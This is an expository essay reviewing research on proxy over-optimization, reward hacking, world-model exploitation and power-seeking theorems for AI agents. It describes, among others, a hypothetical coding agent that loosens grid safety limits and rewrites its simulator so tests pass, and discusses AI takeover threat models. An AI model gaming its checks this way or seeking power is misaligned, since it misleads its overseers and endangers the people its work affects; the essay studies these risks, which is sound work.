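The optimistic theorem can fail if the error depends even modestly on a plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues consider scores that are exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for ordinary ones, those with a true value between −1 and 1. The noise follows a bell curve and averages zero. As the minimum score rises, nearly all the plans that reach it are ordinary ones with large positive errors, so their expected value can't rise without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out to 1, because the better ordinary plans need smaller errors to reach the minimum.) This happens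 even though the scores are more accurate than if every plan were noisy, because excellent plans can no longer be overrated too. Experiments have found that a language model's answers can get worse under heavy optimization of a learned reward, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence is the reason.

Optimizing a stated objective can also make outcomes worse when resources are limited. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, whose sum is the true value. Neither can go below zero, and resources allow only combinations with $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Suppose the world starts at 3 and 3, for a total of 6, and someone maximizes happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. Happiness rises to 4.25, which leaves no resources for beauty, so beauty falls to zero and the total drops to 4.25. If the world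 had started at 2 and 2, the same optimization would have raised the total from 4 to 4.25.

The example uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which fully optimizing a proxy drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. Neth shows that this leaves people worse off than doing nothing if some omitted good is above its minimum today and every achievable world in which that good is at its minimum is worse than today's. This is easy to believe for many things that people forget to write into objectives. Neth concedes that the argument is about the long run and can't be used to predict when the decline begins.

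### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

The obvious remedy is to write a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information such an objective would need to contain.

In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward $r^*$, which gives each possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome can be an entire course of events, not just the end result. The true reward is too complicated to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy $\hat r$, which must be chosen without using what the agent later learns about its environment. The agent learns the probability of each outcome under each strategy, then follows the strategy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls both rewards "consequentialist" because they depend only on outcomes and never directly on the agent's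 actions.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the best expected reward available to an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, leaving the world around it mostly unaffected. The second is the best expected reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximizes an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume that the second benchmark is much lower than the first, place a safety threshold between the two, and call any performance below that threshold catastrophic.

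One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of shutdowns, and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score is excellent until the grid suffers a serious blackout. An agent that typed random characters would not have caused this blackout, because its code would never have been accepted.

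Their first theorem gives the least information a safe proxy could contain:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right].$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward, and the designer can't convey this information in a shorter fixed-length message. The threshold is $v$, and $b$ is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The term $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed.

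The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. One outcome wouldn't be enough, because it might be impossible to achieve. A designer who asks for a parcel by noon via the east door also has to plan for the east door being locked. The designer therefore needs a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes that the agent works through until it reaches one it can achieve. If each has probability $p$ of being achievable, the list needs about $1/p$ entries.

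For example, if the threshold is $v=0.5$ and optimizing an unrelated objective is nearly worthless ($b=0.001$), the bracket is about 4 bits.

| Attainability $p$ | Least information | As storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 bits | 50 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | half a megabyte |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits | half a gigabyte |
| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | half a terabyte |

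Attainability matters far more than $b$. Making $b$ a thousand times smaller raises the bracket only from 4 bits to 9. Half a gigabyte of information is not prohibitive, since developers train language models on far more text, much of it about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by arguing that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent, with all its future prompts and logs, might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket alone to reach one terabyte at $v=0.5$, $b$ would have to be about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. A value that small isn't absurd if outcomes are terabyte-long logs, because almost every possible log is meaningless noise. But a person could rule out the noise with one short instruction. The theorem excludes such instructions by assuming that the rewards of different outcomes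 are independent, so learning that one log is worthless tells an agent nothing about the rewards of the others.

The paper treats this as a limitation and offers a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. Rewards are the same within a cell and independent across cells, and the theorem replaces $p$ with the attainability of the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes needn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If they always are, a cell is no easier to reach than any outcome in it.

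The bound depends heavily on that argument. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each achievable with probability one in a million. If either all of them are achievable or none are, the bound stays at 4 million bits. If their achievability is independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is achievable, and the bound falls to about 6 bits. A warehouse or a power grid falls somewhere in between, and the paper doesn't measure where. A small lower bound wouldn't prove that a short objective is safe, only that the theorem no longer rules out a safe one.

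A third theorem concerns weaker optimizers. The agent starts from the best strategies available without any knowledge, then shifts its choices toward strategies with higher proxy reward, by an amount that depends on a pressure setting $\lambda$. No matter how few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ with which the agent does better than at the start, provided that some of its starting strategies may really be better than others. The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak signal of the true reward with random noise. With this proxy, the expected true reward rises as $\lambda$ increases from zero, so a small enough positive $\lambda$ improves on the starting point.

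Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law" and describe the outcomes as valuable, but their theorem guarantees only that some setting produces an improvement, which may be tiny. The designer has no method for finding that setting.

### Should the worst case be the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that these dangers call for a limit on how far anyone optimizes general-purpose AI. They call the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its training objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Training never quite achieves this, because the network may be unable to represent the ideal behavior, the training data are a finite sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best available weights. The resulting gap between the training objective and the model's behavior adds to the gap between what developers want and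 the proxy they write down.

To judge how dangerous the gaps between a proxy and the true goal are, Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical work that includes El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* drops the assumption that the proxy's errors are independent of the true goal. It shows that further optimization can then be useful, useless or actively harmful, depending on how likely extreme errors are. In the harmful case, the true goal gets worse as the proxy improves, sometimes without limit. Maier and colleagues consider this a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. Developers can't check whether it applies to their system, since measuring the errors would require the true goal in mathematical form. They therefore can't predict when further optimization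 will start to do harm, so Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop early or restrict what the model can represent.

The claim that nobody can tell beforehand when further optimization will start to make outcomes worse is persuasive. The claim that harm is likely needs more support. Not knowing the shape of the errors isn't evidence that they have the worst shape, and the available test of reward networks weakly suggests that they don't. The three training failures can also reduce harm as well as cause it, because a model that only partly satisfies a flawed objective exploits the flaw less.

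Designers also have some influence over the tails. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, and the warehouse owners could cap the points for any one run. But bounded rewards are a drawback where extreme results matter. Once a stock-trading agent's reward reaches its limit, a larger gain or loss doesn't change it.

People may not need to know in advance when further optimization will start making outcomes worse, if they can recognize it when it happens. Neth suggests optimizing until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving, but it fails if the damage is sudden, hidden or irreversible. The warehouse owners would hear about soft bumps within days, but the grid operator wouldn't learn of the loosened limits until the blackout.

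### A fixed proxy, wherever it is kept

The equation $U=V+X$ applies whether the score is a readable line of arithmetic or a network sealed in a chip, and whether a planner selects among plans in the warehouse or engineers select among policies in a simulator. These results are about strong optimization of any fixed proxy, so they count against an objective slot only if having one leads to stronger optimization or to worse errors in the cases that matter.

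An explicit objective could still help if people can replace it. The information bound applies to a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment, but people can update a replaceable objective after that. Marklund and colleagues suggest research on continual updating, and on when a trained policy with fixed weights is safe, since it might behave as if it were optimizing an objective.

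## Do planners exploit a flawed objective more than trained policies do?

The warehouse owners could use the same flawed formula for two robots, one that plans with it and one that only learned from it in training. Since the formula ignores soft bumps, either robot may nudge people out of its way. Planning with an explicit objective makes this problem worse only if the planning robot exploits more flaws in the formula, or more harmful ones, than the trained robot does.

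### Why a policy might stay near what it has seen

Suppose the owners install processors a thousand times faster. The planning robot can now compare far more plans, so its next decision may be unlike any it has made before. The policy robot makes the same decision it would have made on the old processors, only slightly sooner. Conjecture argues on these grounds that direct optimizers are probably the more dangerous kind. With enough computing power, a planner can depart from its past behavior without limit, while a policy can go only as far as its network generalizes, and today's networks don't generalize well far outside their training data.

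Conjecture thinks that using more computing power for training doesn't remove this limit, because it only brings the policy closer to the pattern in the data. Suppose someone asks a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain people's guesses about what such a book might say, but not the book itself, so a perfect model of the data would produce an excellent imitation of those guesses. The limit makes the policy less capable but also safer. If dangerous behavior is rare in the data, better training should make it rarer in the policy, and the main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly.

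Conjecture concedes that training might produce a network that searches internally, in which case people would be running a planner while believing it was a policy. One reader of the essay complained that this possibility deserved more than a postscript. The reader argued that companies want systems that are good at reaching goals, so they will eventually find out how to train networks that search.

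Another reader objected that a trained policy can exploit a flawed objective even if no network ever searches. Training by trial and error reinforces the policy's own attempts that score well, and more computing power allows more attempts. If nudging people aside scores well in the simulator, the robot will sooner or later try it, and nudging will become part of the training data. The policy can then stay close to its data and still nudge people. Removing every such solution from the data could be as hard as removing it from a planner's search.

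The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much this kind of training can change a system's behavior. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behavior, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote David Silver of DeepMind on the program's 40 days of training. By playing against itself, it rediscovered corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which professionals now study. AlphaGo Zero isn't a pure policy, because it combines trained networks with search, but its play changed during training as the networks learned from games played with the help of search.

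Conjecture's argument is therefore most convincing for a policy that imitates a fixed record, as Octo imitates recorded demonstrations. It is much weaker for the warehouse policy, because engineers trained that policy to score well on the formula. Its past behavior includes whatever the formula rewarded, including behavior it rewarded by mistake.

### One proxy, optimized in two ways

One reader of Conjecture's essay pointed out that an existing experiment had compared the two kinds of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used early language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series to study how the true quality of a model's answers changes under increasingly strong optimization of a learned score.

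Measuring true quality would have taken an enormous number of human ratings, so the researchers instead used a reward network with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy networks with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy in two ways.

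In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a program picks the one that the proxy scores highest. This is a very simple form of direct optimization, because it runs a new search for every prompt. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to adjust the language model's weights until it writes high-scoring answers on the first try. This is amortized optimization, and the model no longer needs the proxy once training ends. The gold model scored the answers from both methods.

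Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original model's. The gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d).$$

The constants depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. In both formulas, the true score rises, peaks and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps going up. The formulas imply that best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at twice the distance of the peak, or 4 times the divergence, and that reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The experiments didn't follow every curve that far. But the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted to data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

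For each unit of divergence, reinforcement learning both improved and spoiled the answers more slowly than best-of-$n$ did. Gao and colleagues warn against reading this as an advantage for trained policies, because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding any optimization. Best-of-$n$ adds much less of this unrelated divergence. Choosing among 60,000 answers produces a divergence of only about 10 nats, and reaching 24 would take roughly 70 billion answers. In these experiments, the trained policy moved much further from its earlier behavior than the search did.

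The two methods looked similar when compared at equal proxy scores, which is a fairer comparison. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. So the one close comparison of searching and training on the same flawed score provides no evidence that searching is inherently worse.

But best-of-$n$ is a mild kind of search, because it can choose only from answers that the original model would plausibly write. The warehouse planner repeatedly adjusts a plan to raise its score, and could end up with one that no sensible policy would suggest. Gao and colleagues also note that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that stronger ones might not follow the same pattern. Because the gold model is also a trained network, its mistakes may resemble the proxy's, which would make the proxy look more reliable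 than it is.

Gao and colleagues also found that penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning worked only like stopping early and didn't improve the model's true score at a given divergence. Replacing the proxy looks more promising. If developers divide the training into $k$ equal stretches and train a fresh proxy before each one, the formula predicts an extra true score of $\beta' d\log k$, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, but it suggests that being able to replace the objective helps with training as well as planning.

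### Later tests of searching and training

Newer training methods skip the reward network and adjust the language model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods avoid over-optimization. They used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality, and the reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length, which models often exploit, didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. The policies were over-optimized even though training used no separate scoring network, so leaving out a separate objective component doesn't remove the risk.

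Search at the moment of answering has attracted more attention since then because developers increasingly devote computing power to it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), cites earlier findings that best-of-$n$ often wins more comparisons than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of such methods, including best-of-$n$. This can't hold for every proxy, since the best of $n$ plans keeps improving when errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The paper's remedy, an algorithm called HedgeTune, looks for the search setting at which true quality peaks. Operators of a planner can turn such a setting down within seconds, but if they have trained a policy too far, they need an earlier copy of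 its weights.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with current models. A reward network with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The question this time was how much optimization a proxy can support, given the number of comparisons $M$ it learned from. In a simplified model, where the rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

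$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the divergence allowed, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't help, because the proxy provides no further information. The limit rises very slowly with data. If $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

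The experiments covered the same range. For each proxy, the researchers found the number of answers, up to 8,192, at which true quality peaked. The height of the peak grew almost exactly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies.

The results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-$n$ with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. This version gives each of the same 8,192 answers a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score, so it can't produce new answers and its divergence can't exceed $\log 8{,}192$, about 9 nats. They leave real training, which has no such limit, to future work. Their theorem is more informative here than the experiment because it shows that, in their model, searching and training run out of useful information at the same point.

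### Errors in the world model

A planner can also choose a bad plan when its objective is perfect, if its world model is wrong about where the plan leads. A trained policy doesn't need a world model to run, but if engineers trained it inside one, it can learn to depend on that model's mistakes.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found an example in a version of the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a world model on them. They then trained a policy with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside the world model, and tested it in the real game.

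In early runs, the policy learned movements that stopped the monsters simulated by the world model from firing. When a fireball did start to form, other movements could make it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy also received the world model's internal state as an input, which made the tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the imaginary game less predictable by turning up a noise setting. They trained a policy at each of five settings and tested each one in 100 real games.

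| Noise setting | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the two policies with near-perfect imaginary scores had learned nothing useful. With more noise, tricks that depended on exact predictions stopped working, and the policy had to learn to dodge. At a noise setting of 1.15, it scored higher in the real game than in the imaginary one. At 1.30, the imaginary game was so hard that the policy learned less from it.

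The top row of the table is a weaker example of exploitation than it looks. At that setting, the monsters in the world model never fired whatever the policy did, so the policy had no flaw to seek out and no reason to learn to dodge. A world model that is merely wrong can harm its users as much as one with flaws that an optimizer searches for.

The agent in this example was a policy found by an evolutionary algorithm, not a planner. The algorithm tried many versions and kept those that survived longest, which was enough to find the tricks. Dharna and colleagues, whose collection holds 26 accounts, describe models trained by reinforcement learning as exceptionally prone to hacking their objectives. These cases show that a system can exploit its objective without a planner, though a collection of surprises can't show how common that is.

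A planner using the same Doom model would score its plans by the same false predictions, so it could find the same tricks. Its one advantage would be that it sees the real game after every move and could notice that the fireball was still coming. In the comments on Conjecture's essay, its author adds that small prediction errors soon make long plans nearly worthless, which is why practical planners replan at every step. Frequent replanning stops a mistaken plan from running to the end, but the planner can make a similar mistake in its next search, and replanning comes too late if the first action does the harm.

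The timing also affects which exploits engineers can catch in advance. A policy learns its exploits during training, so engineers can test the finished weights before anyone relies on them. A planner, however, may find a new exploit while in use, in a situation nobody tested.

Recent robot planners show milder problems, such as V-JEPA 2 making short movements and RoboJEPA's arm dropping objects when it used a smaller world model. But the tests didn't vary how much the planners searched, so they don't show whether more search would have made these errors worse.

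Ha and Schmidhuber discuss two remedies besides noise. One is to use world models that estimate their own uncertainty, which helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The other, which they recommend for harder tasks, is to let the agent act in the real environment, retrain the world model on what happens, and repeat. Each round corrects the model in the places where the agent has gone and may have found errors to exploit. But the agent will make mistakes in the real world along the way, and a robot that works around people can't safely make all of them.

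Another remedy is to keep the planner close to behavior in the training data. LeWAM's small penalty for straying from its policy's suggestions should steer the planner away from actions that its world model wasn't trained on, although the tests didn't separate that benefit from the others. The penalty also makes the planner more like a policy, so good plans that nobody demonstrated become harder to find.

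### A child who wants good ratings

In 2022, an alignment researcher argued that designers shouldn't build an agent around an evaluator, however carefully they write the evaluator. He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about plans that she would rate as hard-working and well-behaved, or about working hard and behaving well.

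At first, the boy acts the same whether he cares about his mother's ratings or about working hard. But the boy who cares about ratings gradually comes to understand his mother's judgment better than she does. Her crush on the gym teacher unconsciously raises her opinion of any plan that involves him, so the boy starts spending time near the gym. Many years later, when he is far more intelligent, he finds that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at a particular angle, would make his mental model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, so he draws them. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a plan, because it contains no work. If he realizes that his own judgment can be fooled, he'll try to avoid that, since being fooled would lead to less real work.

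The researcher concludes that an agent built to maximize an evaluator's output works against its own purpose. One part searches for anything that earns a high rating, the other has to resist being exploited by that search, and the designers spend resources on both. Choosing a simpler goal doesn't help. An evaluator that only judges whether a machine has planted flowers can still give absurdly high ratings to plans that plant none. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand a planner of comparable intelligence.

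He objects to agents that pursue a rating as their main or only goal. He accepts developers using ratings during training, and an agent thinking of a few plans and picking the one that seems best. The planner in an objective slot comes close to the kind of agent he objects to, especially if it searches widely, because it keeps whichever plan gets the best rating.

### How would the mother do it?

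One critic replied that the comparison assumes the mother can give her son the right values, which is the hard part. She might instead raise a boy who values challenging work, and he would enroll in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, if engineers want a robot to care about making diamonds but once reward it for holding up a photograph of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, it may learn to care about photographs.

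The critic sees the same problem in both designs. In each, some process uses people's partial knowledge of what is good to select an agent's plans. Strong selection will amplify any error in that process, whether the error is in an evaluator or in the agent's values. Pointing out that evaluators have errors therefore doesn't show that values are safer. Showing that would require comparing the sizes of the errors.

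The researcher answered that some errors are tolerable in an agent's values but not in an evaluator. A boy who sometimes cares too much about candy can still be a good student, but a single wildly overrated plan is enough to mislead an agent that searches all possible plans. He added that the boy with good values tries to avoid mistakes in his own judgment, while the boy who wants high ratings looks for them.

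His critic doubted that the line is so clear. Suppose a robot really does value diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves a few impurities. It has to decide whether the products still count as diamonds, and because even tiny savings add up across thousands of factories, it will keep testing the limits of that concept. The robot would see this as a clever way to make diamonds, but the engineers may see a machine exploiting a flaw in what they taught it. Another critic argued more generally that giving the agent values of its own hides the conflict between its aims and its designers' aims without ending it.

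Critics also thought the argument's standard for evaluators was too high. An evaluator can have errors as long as the planner can't find them, and designers could give the evaluator access to the planner's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan.

The case of the two boys shows that a fixed rating is dangerous to maximize over a very wide range of plans, which agrees with Byrnes's argument about the critic in LeCun's design. But it offers no reliable way to produce the better motive it describes, and its author says he doesn't know how to do this perfectly. The critics show that errors can enter an agent's values, but not that these errors would be as large or as harmful as an evaluator's. The experiment by Gao and colleagues gives the critics some support. Its trained models weren't searching for high proxy scores when they answered, yet their answers got worse in much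 the same way as those picked by a search. But these models were trained hard against a single fixed proxy, and a gentler way of teaching values might do better.

### The cost of giving up planning

Critics who accept the danger still see a practical difficulty in avoiding planners, because planning is useful. One wrote that avoiding them makes sense if planning turns out not to help much or if everyone can be persuaded not to use it, but that otherwise somebody has to find out how to get its benefits safely. Another added that an agent that doesn't maximize would lose to an equally well-equipped one that does in fair competition.

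The researcher thinks this gets the advantage backwards. An agent that considers every possible plan has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from the worst of them. A sensible agent thinks about what is worth considering and never examines most plans, just as a person going to the store considers at most two or three routes. He admits he has no method for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

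However, one of the critics pointed out that people are a doubtful model of safety. They have their own values and consider few plans, yet they still invent cults and destructive ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would have at least as many chances to go wrong in this way.

It is still unclear how much an agent would lose by not planning, because the comparison of V-JEPA 2 with Octo was too small and uneven to settle it. The answer probably also depends on the job. A robot may need little planning in a warehouse where every day is alike, but it has to work out something new when it finds a collapsed shelf across its route.

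Considering only a few plans isn't enough to make an agent safe either, because the policy that suggests them may have learned from the same flawed objective. Suppose the warehouse planner chooses among three suggestions from a policy trained on the formula that ignores soft bumps. All three may involve nudging someone aside, and the planner will then pick the fastest.

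## Does being able to take any goal make an agent seek power?

The warehouse owners can have their robot restock shelves in the morning and unload trucks in the afternoon by changing the goal in its objective slot. Some researchers think this flexibility is itself dangerous, because they expect an agent that can take almost any goal to seek power under most of those goals.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to gather resources and computing power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that even a harmless goal could then have harmful side effects. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expected such systems to try to survive, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged. Bostrom also expected them to seek better technology, and he held that almost any level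 of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, people can guess much of what a superintelligent machine will do in pursuit of its final goal without being able to guess the goal itself, and some of those actions bring it into conflict with them. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares such machines to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to refuel. The danger it describes comes from indifference to people and doesn't require malice.

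### Counting goals in Pac-Man

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a version of this claim by counting. Its simplest example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately, and if he goes right, he gets either a cherry or an apple.

A utility function gives each ending a number. Suppose the numbers are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them.

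| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

An agent that picks the best ending dies under two of these utility functions and survives under four, because two of the three endings require Pac-Man to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli call going right power-seeking because only a living Pac-Man still has options. This is a much weaker sense of "power" than the one in Bostrom's warnings.

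To generalize, let $\theta$ be whatever setting steers an agent's decisions, such as its utility function. The orbit of $\theta$ is the set of all its rearrangements,

$$\text{Orbit}(\theta)=\{\phi\cdot\theta : \phi \in S_d\},$$

where $S_d$ contains every permutation of $d$ items. The six rows of the table form one orbit. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of endings, here the ghost and the two fruits. Within an orbit, let $N_A$ be the number of settings that make the agent more likely to end in $A$ than in $B$, and $N_B$ the number that do the opposite.

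Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if there are $n$ permutations that each turn every $A$-favoring setting into an allowed $B$-favoring one, and no two of these permutations ever produce the same setting. Their theorem is that every orbit then satisfies

$$N_B \ \ge\ n\,N_A.$$

The proof starts from the $A$-favoring settings, which are the two ghost rows. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's turns them into the two cherry rows, and swapping it with the apple's turns them into the two apple rows. Each permutation produces a group of $B$-favoring settings as large as the original group, and these groups don't overlap, so $B$-favoring settings outnumber $A$-favoring ones by at least $n$ to 1. With one ghost and 99 kinds of fruit, the ratio would be 99 to 1.

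An earlier theorem, by Turner and other colleagues, covered only agents that maximize their reward perfectly. The newer theorem also covers much cruder agents, such as one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. That agent survives for five of the six numbers.

An objective slot is a setting of this kind. If the planner can pursue any of the six utility functions, most objectives its owners could put in the slot will lead it away from the ghost. The owners can't easily give up this flexibility, because the agent's usefulness depends on it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as learning methods become more useful, they will also become more retargetable.

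### What the theorem says about a slot

The theorem counts possible settings but doesn't give the probability of each. If the owners always put the first row of the table into the slot, Pac-Man dies every time. Surviving in four of the six settings means a two-thirds chance of survival only if someone picks the setting at random.

Agents that aren't seeking anything can also count as retargetable. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples ignores its utility function and chooses among the three endings at random. It gets a fruit two-thirds of the time under every setting, so it meets the definition.

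The theorem also applies to trained policies. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. If engineers can get a different policy by rewarding different behavior, the process can be retargetable even when nobody can give the finished policy a new goal. The theorem alone therefore doesn't imply that an agent with an objective slot is more dangerous than a policy robot.

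A slot does let people change a single system's goal while it is in use. The warehouse owners might try a thousand objectives in a year, each tested far less than a policy that engineers spent months training. If one objective in a thousand leads to serious harm, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of theirs will. They can remove a bad objective within seconds, which helps if they notice the harm in time. A policy that takes its goal as an input, as Octo does with its photographs, carries the same risk, so the risk comes from making the goal replaceable rather than from planning.

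Turner drew stronger conclusions from these results in his dissertation that year than in his paper with Tadepalli. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the dissertation, predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. It put the chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. According to a footnote in the paper with Tadepalli, reward adjusts a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will try to get reward in new situations.

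This reservation matters more for the policy robot than for the planning robot. The policy may not be pursuing its reward function, so knowing that most reward functions favor survival doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. The planner does score its plans by whatever objective it is given, so knowing what share of objectives favor survival is more informative about its behavior.

### Would random goals favor power?

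In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random, then works out what it would probably choose. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to satisfy the agent, that high and low satisfaction are equally likely, and that learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The Pac-Man table shows the same thing, since the ghost beats the cherry in three of the six rows.

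Biases appear when an agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. The last of these biases is essentially what Turner and Tadepalli counted. Suppose an agent sees a new prize each day for ten days and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, it will pass up the first one nine times out of ten.

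Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or resources. In his example, an agent playing Russian roulette can either take a safe option that ends the game or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Pulling the trigger is the only way to reach further choices, so an agent with random desires that picks a whole plan in advance will usually pull it. Wiping out humanity also wouldn't clearly give an agent more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

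Even a real bias toward an act may not make it likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim against Gallow and against Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an early version of a paper discussed below. It measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival fits this description fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power fit too,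 to the extent that they help with every goal.

Gallow objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful, just as birthday candles are useful if they are free. Tarsney replies that his results have consequences even when gaining power requires a sacrifice, because an agent that expects to benefit from having more options may accept some sacrifice or risk to get them.

He concedes that real options often can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it raise any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that accepts any outcome except one disaster prefers the veto, because it avoids the disaster for certain and the boost avoids it only 92% of the time. An agent that wants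 exactly one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't say which option gives it more power.

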